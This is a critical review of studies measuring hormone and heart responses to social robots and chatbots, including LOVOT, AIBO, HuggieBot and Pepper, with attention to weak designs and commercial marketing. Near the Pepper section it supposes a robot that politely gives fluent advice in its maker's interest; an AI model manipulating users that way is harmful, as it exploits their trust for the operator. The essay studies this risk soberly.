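An object may not need to move to be comforting. Hugvie is a cushion shaped like a person with open arms. Its head has a pocket for a mobile phone, so the user can hug it while talking to someone. The Asahi Shimbun (2013) described an experiment by Osaka University and the research institute ATR in which 18 women aged around 65 each spoke for 15 minutes with the same male student. Nine hugged the cushion and nine used an ordinary phone. Cortisol fell in the women who hugged the cushion.

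Nine people per group is a very small sample, but later experiments had similar results. *Intimacy in Phone Conversations* describes a trial with 29 older Danes, including men, in which anxiety fell among those who talked through Hugvie. In *A huggable device can reduce the stress of calling an unfamiliar person*, autistic people phoned a stranger both with and without the cushion, and found the call less stressful with it. Participants in all three experiments were talking to a real person, so Hugvie may have made human company more comforting rather than replacing it.

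### Stress, then a hug

The most direct test of the stress explanation is to frighten people and then let a robot comfort them. Alexis Block did this in *HuggieBot* (2021), a doctoral dissertation at ETH Zurich. The robot, also called HuggieBot, is 1.75 metres tall and has padded arms, heating pads and an inflated chest that senses when someone pats, rubs or squeezes it. It squeezes back and lets go when the person does. Block compared its hugs with those of a friendly stranger.

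Block recruited 57 people in Stuttgart and analysed 52, after removing five for inappropriate behaviour or not following instructions. Each person first went through a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to induce stress in a laboratory. They gave a five-minute speech to three stern "experts" in white coats on why they deserved their dream job. They then counted down from 1,022 in steps of 13, starting again at the sound of a buzzer after every mistake, and several were in tears by the end.

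They then spent ten minutes in one of five situations, with 10 or 11 people in each:

- an actress who hugged them naturally
- the same actress imitating the robot's movements and avoiding eye contact
- HuggieBot hugging them properly
- HuggieBot closing its arms without touching them
- an empty room.

About 35 minutes after the stress test, everyone hugged the working robot. Block collected saliva seven times over the 3.5-hour session.

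After the first hugging session, 9 of the 11 people HuggieBot had hugged properly said they would hug it again, compared with 8 of the 10 whom the actress had hugged naturally. Only 5 of the 11 people from the empty room wanted to go back there. One participant worried that the actress was tired of hugging, while another said she could hug the robot for longer because she didn't feel shy. But 9 of the 10 people who had received a natural human hug said it had helped them more than the later robot hug, and some mentioned the actress's breathing and heartbeat.

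Hormone levels did not match these preferences. Cortisol changed substantially over the session, but its course did not differ reliably between the five groups (p = 0.86), nor did the groups differ significantly at any of the seven sampling points. Block nevertheless concludes from the cortisol data that any hug is better than none, because only the empty-room group showed a significant rise from before the stress test to after the ten-minute session. This repeats the error in the original comparison of dogs and wolves, since comparing the groups directly showed no significant difference. Negative feelings also dropped sharply in the empty-room group, where people sat alone.

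Oxytocin did not change significantly overall across the seven samples (p = 0.32). It rose between arrival and the final sample in the people whom the actress had hugged naturally, but the rise was barely significant (p = 0.049), and by then they had also hugged the robot. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result. The groups also differed on arrival, when people assigned to the proper robot hug already had higher oxytocin than those assigned to the natural human hug or the empty room.

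These results fit poorly with the stress explanation of the PARO finding. If salivary oxytocin rises with stress and falls with relief, it should have risen after the speech and the arithmetic, but no rise was detected. Nor did people arrive with high oxytocin that fell as they settled in.

The experiment may have been too weak to detect such changes. The groups were small, and Block notes that the laboratory skipped a step that removes contaminants and used an assay kit that some experts consider less reliable. However, the participants had volunteered for hugs during a pandemic, and most of those who wrote in to take part said they felt starved of hugs, which should, if anything, have made a response easier to find.

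### Comfort without an oxytocin surge

In *The Potential of a Robot Presence in Close Relationship*, Nakae, Bu-Omer and colleagues (2025) report higher oxytocin and lower cortisol in people hugged by a large robot bear called Moffuly, and describe these changes as favourable. They gave 19 people painful heat and took blood rather than saliva. The bear hugged the participants during one round of heat, and they reported less pain and better mood with it.

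The design can't support the claim that the bear raised oxytocin. Every session tested the heat alone before the heat with the robot, so getting used to the pain and the laboratory could explain part of the change in both pain and hormones. Before the hug, people also talked for half an hour with a hidden human operator who spoke through the bear, so any hormonal change could be a response to human company.

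These experiments support the claim that touching a soft machine comforts people, at least for an hour or so. Different laboratories found an effect on pain with different robots, and people consistently reported enjoyment. The effect on pain is often small, though, and some of it probably comes from just holding something soft. The evidence does not support an oxytocin surge. Oxytocin fell with PARO, perhaps fell with the wearable robot, and did not clearly change with HuggieBot. The one reported rise comes from an experiment that can't separate the robot's effect from other causes.

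*Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* (Eckstein, Mamaev and colleagues, 2020) proposes that touch acts as a safety signal. Certain nerve fibres in the skin respond best to slow stroking at skin temperature and send signals to a brain region called the insula. The insula can dampen the amygdala, which helps to trigger fear and stress responses. If this is right, a warm machine could calm someone through the same pathway as a person could, even without a relationship between them. This is still a hypothesis, because most research on how the brain processes safety signals has used visual cues rather than touch.

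PARO's makers chose its features for their emotional effect, so it meets one of the conditions for exploitation. But nothing in these experiments suggests that an hour with it leaves anyone worse off, and people in pain seem to benefit slightly.

Relationships do matter when the touch is human. Geva and colleagues cite experiments in which holding a partner's hand eased pain more than holding a stranger's hand or an object. The same comparison could reveal a bond with a robot, because someone attached to a particular PARO should get more relief from it than from an identical one that is new to them. The robot experiments could not have detected that difference, because almost all the participants had first encountered their robot that day.

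## Living with a robot pet: LOVOT owners and the AIBO comparison with dogs

Bonds usually take weeks or months to form, so people who have spent that long with a robot should provide better evidence than people who have just met one. Two studies measured hormone levels in such people. The first compared women who owned a LOVOT with women who didn't and found a very large difference in oxytocin. In the second, students spent a month visiting a dog and a month visiting a robot dog, and the oxytocin results were much less clear than its abstract suggests.

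### The LOVOT owners

LOVOT is a wheeled robot 43 centimetres tall, made by the Tokyo company GROOVE X. Its body is as warm as a person's. It uses a camera to follow people, lifts its arms as if asking for a hug, and slowly closes its eyes when someone strokes its belly. It makes seal-like sounds but doesn't speak.

*Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* (Imamura, Gozu and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 women who had lived with a LOVOT for more than two months with 23 women who had no experience of one. The groups were similar in age, and all the women took part in the second half of their menstrual cycle, because oxytocin may vary over the cycle. Each woman collected urine on waking on three consecutive mornings. On the middle day she also spent 15 minutes with a LOVOT in a laboratory furnished like a living room. (In a pilot, people got bored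 by 20 minutes.) Owners brought their own robots, and the other women used the team's.

| Average | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin in morning urine | 2,289 | 1,051 |
| Oxytocin before contact | 1,972 | 937 |
| Oxytocin after contact | 2,078 | 1,003 |
| Cortisol in saliva before contact (µg/dL) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Cortisol in saliva after contact (µg/dL) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Time spent stroking the robot (seconds) | 358 | 348 |
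| Time spent hugging the robot (seconds) | 39.8 | 5.2 |
| Dependent attachment score | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Anxiety score before contact | 42.5 | 35.1 |
| Anxiety score after contact | 39.6 | 34.2 |

The oxytocin values are corrected for urine dilution using creatinine, a waste product that the body excretes at a fairly steady rate. The article gives the unit as picograms per millilitre in some places and picograms per millilitre of creatinine in others, whereas adjusted values are usually given per milligram of creatinine. This makes the absolute numbers hard to compare with those from other studies, but the comparison between the two groups doesn't depend on the unit.

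Owners had about twice as much oxytocin as non-owners, but 15 minutes with the robot did not raise it significantly in either group, although Imamura and colleagues had predicted a rise in owners. The most obvious way for a robot to raise someone's baseline would be through a small surge with each cuddle, but the researchers found no significant surge.

The test could easily have missed a rise, though. Owners hugged their robots for only 40 seconds on average, and the team collected urine 90 minutes after contact ended, which could have obscured a brief rise.

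### How large the oxytocin gap is

At baseline, the averages for owners and non-owners differed by 1,238 units. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary, was 527 among owners and 186 among non-owners. The pooled figure is about 399, so the averages were 3.1 standard deviations apart.

Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, and men and women differ in height by roughly two. If oxytocin levels followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen owner would have had more oxytocin than a randomly chosen non-owner about 99 times out of 100, and someone could have guessed almost perfectly from a urine sample whether a woman owned a LOVOT.

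The other differences were much smaller. Owners scored about half a standard deviation higher on dependent attachment, a measure of extreme emotional closeness to a pet and dependence on it. They hugged the robot longer, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and imitated its movements more often, but they stroked it for about the same time and did not talk to it significantly more. It would be odd for living with a robot to affect a hormone so much more strongly than behaviour or reported attachment.

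Among the women tested, baseline oxytocin did not correlate with behaviour towards the robot or with how long they had interacted with it. If the robot had doubled owners' oxytocin, one might expect the most affectionate owners to have the most. But the sample was small, and the effect could level off after two months of ownership, so the lack of correlation is only weak evidence against such an effect.

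A gap this large may reflect a measurement problem. The ratio between the groups was nearly constant, at 2.2 for the morning samples and 2.1 both before and after contact. A stable biological difference would produce that pattern, but so would any technical difference that inflated one group's readings by a constant factor, such as analysing the two groups in separate batches. An outside company ran the assays, and the methods section doesn't say whether the company analysed the groups together or knew which samples came from owners. There is no direct evidence of an error, but a replication should mix both groups' samples in the same run and hide their labels.

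### Why owners might differ from other women

The women who owned a LOVOT had chosen to buy one, and the team took no samples from them beforehand. Women with higher oxytocin might be more drawn to robot pets, or something else in their lives might both raise their oxytocin and lead them to buy one.

The questionnaire results fit this explanation fairly well. Owners reported significantly more mental fatigue than non-owners. They also scored higher on loneliness (41.1 against 35.4) and general anxiety (42.5 against 37.5), though these differences fell just short of significance. Some may have bought the robot because they were tired, anxious or lonely. The attachment questionnaire was written for pets, and non-owners had no LOVOT to answer about, so the score may partly measure how a person relates to pets in general, which could also predate the purchase.

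High oxytocin may be a sign of strain. *Are Plasma Oxytocin in Women and Plasma Vasopressin in Men Biomarkers*, a study of young adults in couples, found higher blood oxytocin in women whose relationships were distressed, but not in men. A woman in an unhappy relationship might have high oxytocin and also want a companion that never argues. But Imamura and colleagues cite other studies in which people in better relationships had more oxytocin, so the hormone alone can't show whether the owners were content or unhappy. The article also doesn't report whether the women lived with partners, children or pets, which could matter.

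Self-selection alone is unlikely to explain the size of the gap, however. The average owner's oxytocin was more than six non-owner standard deviations above the non-owners' average. If the non-owners were typical and their levels followed a bell curve, hardly any women would have as much oxytocin as the average owner. Even if such women were especially drawn to robots, there would be too few of them to account for the difference. This argument isn't conclusive, because a sample of 23 can't show how common extreme values are, but it suggests that the study needs replication before anyone bases a theory on it.

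Imamura and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they don't know whether owning the robot raised oxytocin or women with high oxytocin were more likely to want one. They call for a trial that follows the same people for at least six months. But a heading in their results says "Living with a LOVOT increases steady-state urinary oxytocin secretion", which their design can't show.

### Cortisol and anxiety

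The cortisol results are more believable. Cortisol fell by an average of 37.5% in owners and 17.1% in non-owners. At least 75 minutes passed between the two saliva samples, so settling in or cortisol's daily decline could explain some of the fall. To check this, the team compared non-owners' cortisol with and without 15 minutes of LOVOT contact, and found that it fell only with the robot.

This is the study's best evidence that the robot itself had an effect. But, like the PARO experiment, the study compared having the robot with having no robot, so a soft toy might have worked as well. The main text also reports the two changes separately and gives no direct test of the difference between them.

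The team suggests that owners' cortisol fell further because of their relationship with the robot. A simpler explanation is that it had further to fall, since it started somewhat higher than everyone else's and ended at about the same level. Owners had also just brought a 4.2-kilogram robot to the laboratory, which may have been tiring or stressful. No owners sat through the session without a robot, so the study can't show how far their cortisol would have fallen anyway.

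Owners were more anxious than non-owners before contact. Imamura and colleagues propose that the owners missed their robots, which were in another room. That would be separation distress, a sign of attachment. But owners were probably also more anxious in general, and they remained more anxious than non-owners after the reunion. A better test would randomly assign owners to wait with or without their robots and compare their anxiety.

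Anxiety fell by an average of 6.0% in owners and 5.9% in non-owners. Only the owners' decrease was statistically significant, but because the average changes were so similar, this doesn't show that owners benefited more or that bonding with the robot made it more comforting.

### The companies behind the study

The research team included people from GROOVE X, which sells LOVOT, from the cosmetics company Shiseido, and from two universities. One author, Takefumi Kikusui, had also worked on the 2015 dog gaze paper. The study took place at a Shiseido site, and Shiseido's own ethics committee approved it. The data are available on request but not in a public repository.

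Commercial ties don't make the measurements wrong, and the team reported several results its sponsors would not have wanted, including the lack of a rise in oxytocin. But GROOVE X benefits when people believe its robot produces a "bonding hormone", so a replication by a team with no such interest would be very valuable.

GROOVE X already uses the findings to market LOVOT. In one passage on LOVOT's website, the company accurately attributes the oxytocin result to an observational study and says only that it suggests people can form affiliative relationships with robots. In another, it advertises "15 minutes together, less stress" and then calls oxytocin "the bonding hormone", without mentioning that those 15 minutes did not raise oxytocin.

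GROOVE X writes on its website that LOVOT's warmth and responsiveness satisfy people's "innate desire to nurture and feel needed", and that the bond deepens over time and leads to high retention rates. So the company openly chose these cues to encourage attachment, and it sees keeping customers as a benefit. This comes close to the third step towards exploitation, although marketing copy doesn't show which features the engineers tested or what they measured. Owners' higher fatigue and anxiety don't establish the fourth step, harm, because owners may have had both before they got the robot.

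### A month with a dog and a month with AIBO

Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, dealt with self-selection by giving every participant both a dog and a robot in turn. In this crossover design, each person served as her own comparison. The participants were 19 female students at Auburn University in Alabama. The team randomly assigned them to start with either a Labrador retriever or AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and they swapped after a month.

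Each month included 12 sessions of petting, playing and practising commands. The university had bred and trained the Labradors as odour-detection dogs. The AIBOs were Sony's 2018 model, which recognises faces and adapts its behaviour to its owner. The team wiped each robot's memory before a new participant met it, and the participant chose its name, gender, eye colour and collar.

The team collected urine before and after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions with each companion, always in the late afternoon. The main outcome was the change in oxytocin over a session, which is an acute response, whereas the striking LOVOT result concerned baseline levels. The laboratory extracted the samples before analysing them, but the published methods don't mention correcting for dilution, so a student who drank a lot of water during a session could have appeared to lose oxytocin.

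The statistical model found a significant interaction between companion and time (F(2, 37) = 7.09, p = .002), meaning that the difference between dog and robot changed over the month. That doesn't establish that oxytocin responded more to dogs than to AIBOs in any particular session. Klumpe and colleagues tested this separately at each point:

| Session | Test of dog against AIBO | p-value |
|---|---|---|
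| First | t(8) = 0.86 | .416 |
| Sixth | t(8) = −1.30 | .231 |
| Twelfth | t(7) = −2.19 | .064 |

None of the three differences was significant. The last came closest and favoured the dogs, but a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value of about .017. The tests also used little data. A paired test with seven degrees of freedom compares eight people, so fewer than half of the 19 students contributed to the comparison at the end.

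Students who met the dog first had higher oxytocin changes overall than those who met AIBO first (p = .006), although this difference did not appear in a simpler test. It may be due to chance, since the groups were small. But if the first month affected how students responded in the second, the comparison between dog and robot would be less trustworthy, because a crossover design assumes that the effects of the first condition have worn off before the second begins.

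### Where the abstract goes further than the data

Klumpe and colleagues' analysis shows only that the gap in oxytocin change between dogs and AIBOs shifted over the month. The article doesn't report a test of whether oxytocin rose reliably during sessions with dogs or fell reliably with AIBOs. In their abstract, the team writes that "OXT [oxytocin] level change increased during interactions with dogs but decreased with AIBOs", which most readers will take to mean that playing with a dog raises oxytocin and playing with AIBO lowers it. The team states this outright in the discussion.

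The attachment result is stronger but still uncertain. Students completed a pet attachment questionnaire after each month and scored higher for the dog than for AIBO, with a large effect size of 1.02 (t(17) = 3.67, p = .002). But companion had no significant effect in the full statistical model, which also included the order of the companions and the students' openness to new experiences. Klumpe and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is plausible. However, the effect may be smaller than 1.02, because the t-test compared scores that a model had already adjusted for openness, and such scores can vary less than the students' actual answers.

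The students' preference for the dogs is unsurprising, since all but one had owned a dog and the sessions consisted of things dogs are good at. In 79% of 38 questionnaire responses, students said a robot could not be as good a companion as a dog. They praised dogs for their free will and liveliness, and one complained that the human was mostly controlling the robot.

People without a dog may respond differently. Imamura and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which nursing-home residents became as attached to a robotic dog as to a living one over eight weeks. Students who have a dog at home are also not the most likely people to buy an AIBO.

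The crossover study can show whether the same women prefer dogs, but not whether AIBO affects oxytocin, because it had no month with an ordinary toy or no companion. Dogs are an uncertain benchmark, since Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found no reliable rise in oxytocin even when women cuddled their own dogs. If dogs don't reliably raise oxytocin, AIBO's failure to match them is weak evidence about whether people can bond with it.

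### Whether people bond with one particular robot

Neither study tested whether people prefer their own robot to another of the same model, a preference central to attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) proposes four questions about any apparent bond with a robot. Does the relationship last and matter to the person? Does the person prefer this robot to an equivalent one? Does the robot regulate the person's physiology, for example by reducing stress? Does the person turn to it when frightened and explore more confidently when it is near?

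Khan and Blagrove classify the LOVOT result as "non-specific regulation", meaning that the robot's presence had a physiological effect but nothing tied that effect to a particular robot. Cortisol fell even in women meeting a LOVOT for the first time. As with PARO, the research didn't compare a familiar robot with an identical but unfamiliar one. The AIBO study could have made this comparison by replacing the dog with a second AIBO.

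This experiment is unusually easy with robots because researchers can make an identical copy and give it the original's history with the owner, which they can't do with a dog. An owner who still wanted the original would be attached to that particular machine. If she was equally happy with the copy, she might be attached to the robot's memories and personality, which a company can save, change or delete.

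Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people care about a particular machine. After Sony stopped supporting older AIBOs in 2014, some owners paid a repair firm to keep theirs running, which Khan and Blagrove treat as a preference for an individual robot over a working replacement. But Sony didn't release the current AIBO until 2018, so for some owners repair may have been the easiest way to keep an AIBO at all.

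A 2026 study of children by Nozawa and colleagues came closer to testing whether a robot can be a source of security. Families lived with a robot for a week, and the researchers then recorded heart activity while mother and child were apart. According to Khan and Blagrove, children touched the robot more during the separation. This resembles turning to an attachment figure, but the children had no other robot to choose and may have wanted any comforting object. Khan and Blagrove conclude that no published study has shown both a preference for a particular robot and a bodily effect that depends on that robot.

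### Follow-up research

Klumpe and colleagues also scanned the students' brains after each month and planned to publish the results separately, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have done so. The scans might show whether the students' brains responded differently to the dog and AIBO, but results from at most 19 people would probably be hard to interpret.

Newer LOVOT research has focused on well-being. The Temasek Foundation reports that 105 older adults and 66 children with high support needs took part in a 12-week programme with the robot in Singapore. Contact with it was associated with better quality of life and greater happiness among the older adults. These findings don't resolve the dispute about oxytocin.

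*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) is better designed to separate the effects of the robot's behaviour from those of its novelty. Residents in long-term care will either spend time with a LOVOT that moves around and approaches them, spend time with one that sits still and responds only to touch, or continue their usual activities. The trial will mainly measure loneliness, depression, mood and quality of life. If it also took repeated urine samples, starting before the robots arrived, it could test whether living with a LOVOT raises baseline oxytocin.

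## When a humanoid robot breaks social rules

PARO, LOVOT and HuggieBot behaved as their makers intended during the experiments on them. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) instead had a humanoid robot interrupt people and argue badly. Participants' oxytocin rose while their trust in the robot fell, which should not happen if oxytocin is a simple sign of bonding.

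### The Pepper experiment

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives the fullest account of the procedure, in which fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. A hidden person operated the robot from a script. Half the men met an expressive Pepper, which made eye contact, gestured, nodded and occasionally said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a Pepper that spoke the same lines but stayed still.

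Each man went through three interactions with his robot, and each interaction had the same three parts:

- **Conversation.** The man and Pepper chatted for four minutes about travel, music, food or superpowers.
- **Island task.** He imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for one he had not picked.
- **Painting task.** He ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and had a chance to change his ranking.

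In the first two interactions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, talked over the man and asked him to repeat himself. The team chose these errors because they break the rules of conversation, whereas a frozen arm or a dead battery would look like a mechanical fault.

The men wore a forehead sensor for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track oxygen levels in the brain. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs light differently. The sensor is much less precise than an MRI scanner, but the wearer can sit up and talk. The team also collected saliva at three points to measure oxytocin, and the men rated their trust and rapport after each interaction. The researchers used video to count how often each man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.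 This count is a useful addition to the ratings because people can say they trust a robot and still ignore it.

### What changed when Pepper misbehaved

| During the errors | Expressive Pepper | Motionless Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | Fell | Fell |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Oxytocin in saliva | Rose | Rose |
| Activity in two prefrontal regions | Rose | No such pattern |
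| Link between higher oxytocin and lower trust | Strongest | Weaker |

Pepper's influence over the men's choices fell by more than half once it began making errors. Being expressive did not protect it.

It is less clear that expressiveness made things worse, because accounts of the study differ. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply with both robots, but that the loss of trust affected the men's decisions only with the expressive one. Four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence with both robots, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. The evidence that errors damage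 trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that expressiveness adds to the damage.

The accounts also differ slightly on oxytocin. Drexel states that it rose with both versions of the robot, while Ayaz and colleagues describe a rise only for the expressive one. The more distinctive result is that, among men whose expressive robot misbehaved, those with higher oxytocin trusted it less and took its advice less often.

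### The vigilance reading

The researchers interpret the oxytocin as a sign of vigilance. In their view, the hormone makes people more sensitive to socially important events, such as a partner behaving badly. In *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this experiment, Topoglu (2026) calls oxytocin a "social salience signal" rather than a marker of bonding. This would help explain why other studies have linked oxytocin to envy and gloating as well as affection.

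In this account, expressiveness matters because it leads people to hold the robot to social standards. A robot that has been nodding along seems rude if it suddenly talks over someone, while a motionless robot that does the same thing seems broken.

The brain recordings are the main evidence for this difference. Ayaz and colleagues focused on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which monitors uncertainty and detects broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what others intend. When the expressive robot made a mistake, activity rose in both regions and became more coordinated between them.

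The team then looked for a chain connecting all four kinds of measurement. Closer coordination between the two regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence on decisions. The whole chain appeared only with the expressive robot.

"Predicted" here means only a statistical association. The researchers manipulated the robot but not anyone's brain activity or oxytocin, so they can't show that one link caused the next. A man who had already lost patience with Pepper might have become tense, and the tension might have raised his oxytocin. The team describes the analysis as exploratory, and it relies on roughly 25 men per group, which is very few for a chain with four links. As with the dogs and wolves, finding the chain in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ.

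Nor does prefrontal activity reveal what someone is thinking. In another experiment in the dissertation, people worked with a robot on mental tasks, and there it was the well-behaved robot that went with more prefrontal activity. Topoglu suggests that working towards a shared goal engages people in the task, whereas a social conversation makes them watch for errors. That may be right, but it means the same signal can accompany a good partner or a bad one. The sensor also reached only the front of the brain, so it missed deeper regions involved in social processing. (Ayaz, the senior researcher, discloses a minor share in a company that makes these sensors.)

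### Simpler explanations

Bad arguments can explain some of the drop in Pepper's influence without any role for hormones. In the third interaction, the robot defended its choices with illogical reasons, which should persuade people less whoever gives them. It became rude at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rudeness from that of bad reasoning. Testing a robot that interrupted people but argued well would show how much the rudeness mattered.

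The rise in oxytocin could be a response to stress, since being interrupted and asked to repeat yourself is irritating. If oxytocin rose with both robots, as Drexel reports, stress explains this more easily than vigilance does. The men supposedly took the motionless robot's errors as glitches, so they had less reason to be wary of it as a social partner, but they could still have found it annoying.

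The stress explanation would also fit the fall in oxytocin that Geva and colleagues saw after contact with PARO. But it is harder to reconcile with the HuggieBot experiment, in which a far harsher ordeal produced no detectable rise in oxytocin. The Pepper team did not measure cortisol, which would have helped to distinguish stress from vigilance. The two explanations also overlap, because someone who is wary of a partner is usually a little stressed.

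The errors also always came last in the main experiment, after the men had done two rounds of the same tasks, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed. Time in a laboratory probably doesn't raise oxytocin by itself, since oxytocin barely changed in the PARO controls over an hour. But that comparison is limited, because the controls sat without a robot and these men talked with one for two hours.

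The team addressed this with validation analyses that counterbalanced the order, so that the errors did not always come last, and separated the measurements better in time. The results were in the same direction, but Topoglu and colleagues describe the support as small. Order can matter with robots. In a four-day experiment in the dissertation, people who started with an error-prone robot reported more rapport when they switched to a reliable one.

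All the participants were young men who met the same model of robot. The LOVOT and AIBO studies tested only women, so the difference between those results and Pepper's could come from the participants' sex rather than the robots. People also don't always react badly to a robot's mistakes. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), an experiment on robot failures in a turn-taking game, describes earlier findings on how such failures affect users as conflicting, and participants in one experiment liked a faulty robot better than a flawless one. People may find clumsy mistakes endearing but not interruptions.

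### A panel of robot judges

If people respond to a robot socially, they should also care what it seems to think of them. Measuring cortisol is a good way to test this, because a person's cortisol tends to rise when others might judge them badly.

In *Use of a non-human robot audience to induce stress reactivity*, Turner-Cobb, Asif and colleagues (2019) gave people a version of the stress test that Block used with HuggieBot. Participants gave the speech and did the mental arithmetic in front of three NAO robots, which appeared on a life-sized screen and seemed to be watching over a live video call.

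The call was really a recording. Two researchers had operated one NAO by remote control three times, copying the intense stares, bored glances and fidgeting of human panel members. They combined the three performances into one film and added a soundtrack of coughing, muttering and shuffling paper.

The analysis covered 19 people, 16 of them women, after the team excluded one participant with extreme cortisol readings. Cortisol rose significantly from just before the test to just after it (p = .008). The sessions took place in the afternoon, so cortisol's daily rhythm can't explain the rise.

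The heart rate result is weaker than the article's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a significant increase, and heart rate did vary significantly across the three measurements. But the rise from baseline to the test (p = .024) did not meet the team's threshold of .016, corrected for multiple comparisons. Only the drop after the test met it. Participants were also standing and talking during the test, which both raise heart rate.

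The bigger problem is that no comparison group took the test without robots. Timed mental arithmetic is stressful even without an audience, and Turner-Cobb and colleagues acknowledge that the task alone might explain the cortisol response, which was small for this kind of test. In interviews afterwards, six people said they had not found the test stressful, nine said they had found only the tasks stressful, and four said they had found the robots stressful too.

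Participants also probably did not think that only robots were judging them. Just before the test, a researcher told them that the interview panel would be "operating via avatars" from a room along the corridor, so they could reasonably conclude that people were watching through the robots. A researcher also stayed in the room, facing away, while a camera recorded the performance.

Turner-Cobb and colleagues describe a better-designed experiment from 2016, in which people spoke to a real audience, a virtual audience or an empty lecture hall. The real and virtual audiences produced similar stress responses, both greater than the response to the empty hall. So an artificial audience probably can make people feel judged, but the robot panel study does not show that robots do. If a study with proper controls confirmed the effect with robots, it would be a clear case of people having a social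 hormonal response to a machine without affection being involved.

### Giving people oxytocin before they meet a machine

The Pepper experiment measured the oxytocin people produced themselves. Researchers can test cause and effect more directly by giving some people nasal oxytocin and others a placebo.

De Visser, one of the Pepper researchers, and colleagues had already tested oxytocin's effect on trust in automated agents in 2017. According to the review *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals*, oxytocin increased people's trust in human-like agents and their compliance with them, but only when the agents were reliable. This is a single experiment in a field with a poor replication record, but it agrees with the main Pepper result that the machine's performance matters more than the hormone.

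It also shows that the vigilance reading is incomplete. If oxytocin made people follow a reliable agent's advice more often, then it can make them easier to influence under some conditions. University of Zurich researchers found a similar effect with human partners. When they pooled two experiments covering 578 men with a low disposition to trust, oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by almost 17%. In the Pepper experiment, men with more oxytocin trusted less. These findings are compatible because the Zurich experiments tested the effect of a dose, while the Pepper experiment compared men by their oxytocin levels while a robot was being rude to them.

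Oxytocin may also make people more inclined to see machines as social. *A human tendency to anthropomorphize is enhanced by oxytocin* (2015), a study of 60 women, found that a nasal dose increased the tendency to attribute social meaning to non-social things.

That does not necessarily make people kinder to machines. *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* describes an experiment with a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Against a person, people given a placebo preferred tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. Against a computer, they shifted towards cooperating whatever it did. Women given oxytocin kept to tit-for-tat against the computer.

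The researchers suggest that these women were treating the computer as a person. If so, being treated as a person put the computer at a disadvantage, because a player who cooperates unconditionally is much easier to exploit than one who retaliates. Oxytocin did not have this effect in men, so the result can't directly explain how the men in the Pepper experiment reacted.

A hormone response to a machine can therefore mean that someone is treating it as a social partner without having bonded with it. The response also need not make people easier to influence, and with Pepper it was associated with their being harder to influence. So evidence for the first claim in the charge of exploitation, that a cue evokes a bodily response, is not enough to establish the second, that the response changes what people do in the way the operator wants. A company that made its robot more expressive to raise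 users' oxytocin might find that they were quicker to notice its faults.

But Pepper's faults were easy to notice, because it interrupted people and talked nonsense. A robot that listened politely and gave fluent advice in its maker's interest wouldn't break any conversational rules, and nothing in these experiments suggests that oxytocin would make people wary of it.

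## What chatbots have been shown to do to the body

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but researchers have measured physiological responses to chatbots much less often than responses to hugging or stroking robots. Searches of PubMed, arXiv and the general web up to early December 2026 found no study that measured oxytocin before and after a conversation with a language model. The PubMed results covered robots, animals, drugs and human contact instead. It is therefore unknown whether talking to a chatbot raises oxytocin, lowers it or has no effect.

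A chatbot study that measures oxytocin in saliva may find too little to detect. In *Drug-induced social connection*, people talked with a partner after taking a placebo or a drug (MDMA in one experiment, methamphetamine in another). Oxytocin was below the detection limit in 12 of 17 placebo samples in the MDMA experiment and 18 of 19 in the methamphetamine experiment. That limit was roughly a hundredth of the average level that Geva and colleagues reported at the start of the PARO experiment. The gap is probably due more to differences between the assays than to differences between the people. If most readings in a chatbot study were below the detection limit, the study could detect a large rise in oxytocin, but not a small rise or a fall.

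### Heart activity during a chat

The largest experiment so far, reported in *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026), measured heart rate variability in 297 people randomly assigned to talk to a person, talk to a chatbot or be in a control group. Heart rate variability fell in both conversation groups. Talking to a person reduced loneliness and increased feelings of connection more than talking to the chatbot did. The team proposes that human conversation briefly strains the body, which it calls "social activation energy", but brings a larger psychological reward.

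These results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes and doesn't say whether people spoke or typed. If they spoke and the controls sat quietly, speech alone could explain the fall in heart rate variability. The abstract does suggest that such a fall is a poor sign of connection, because it occurred with both the chatbot and the human partner, while the human reduced loneliness more.

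*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed 60 adults who discussed their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. Half used a version that drew on data from a smart ring. Their heart rates were about four beats a minute lower during chats, but the team doesn't attribute this to the chatbot. The other half didn't wear rings, so there was no comparison group for heart rate, and sitting still slows the heart anyway.

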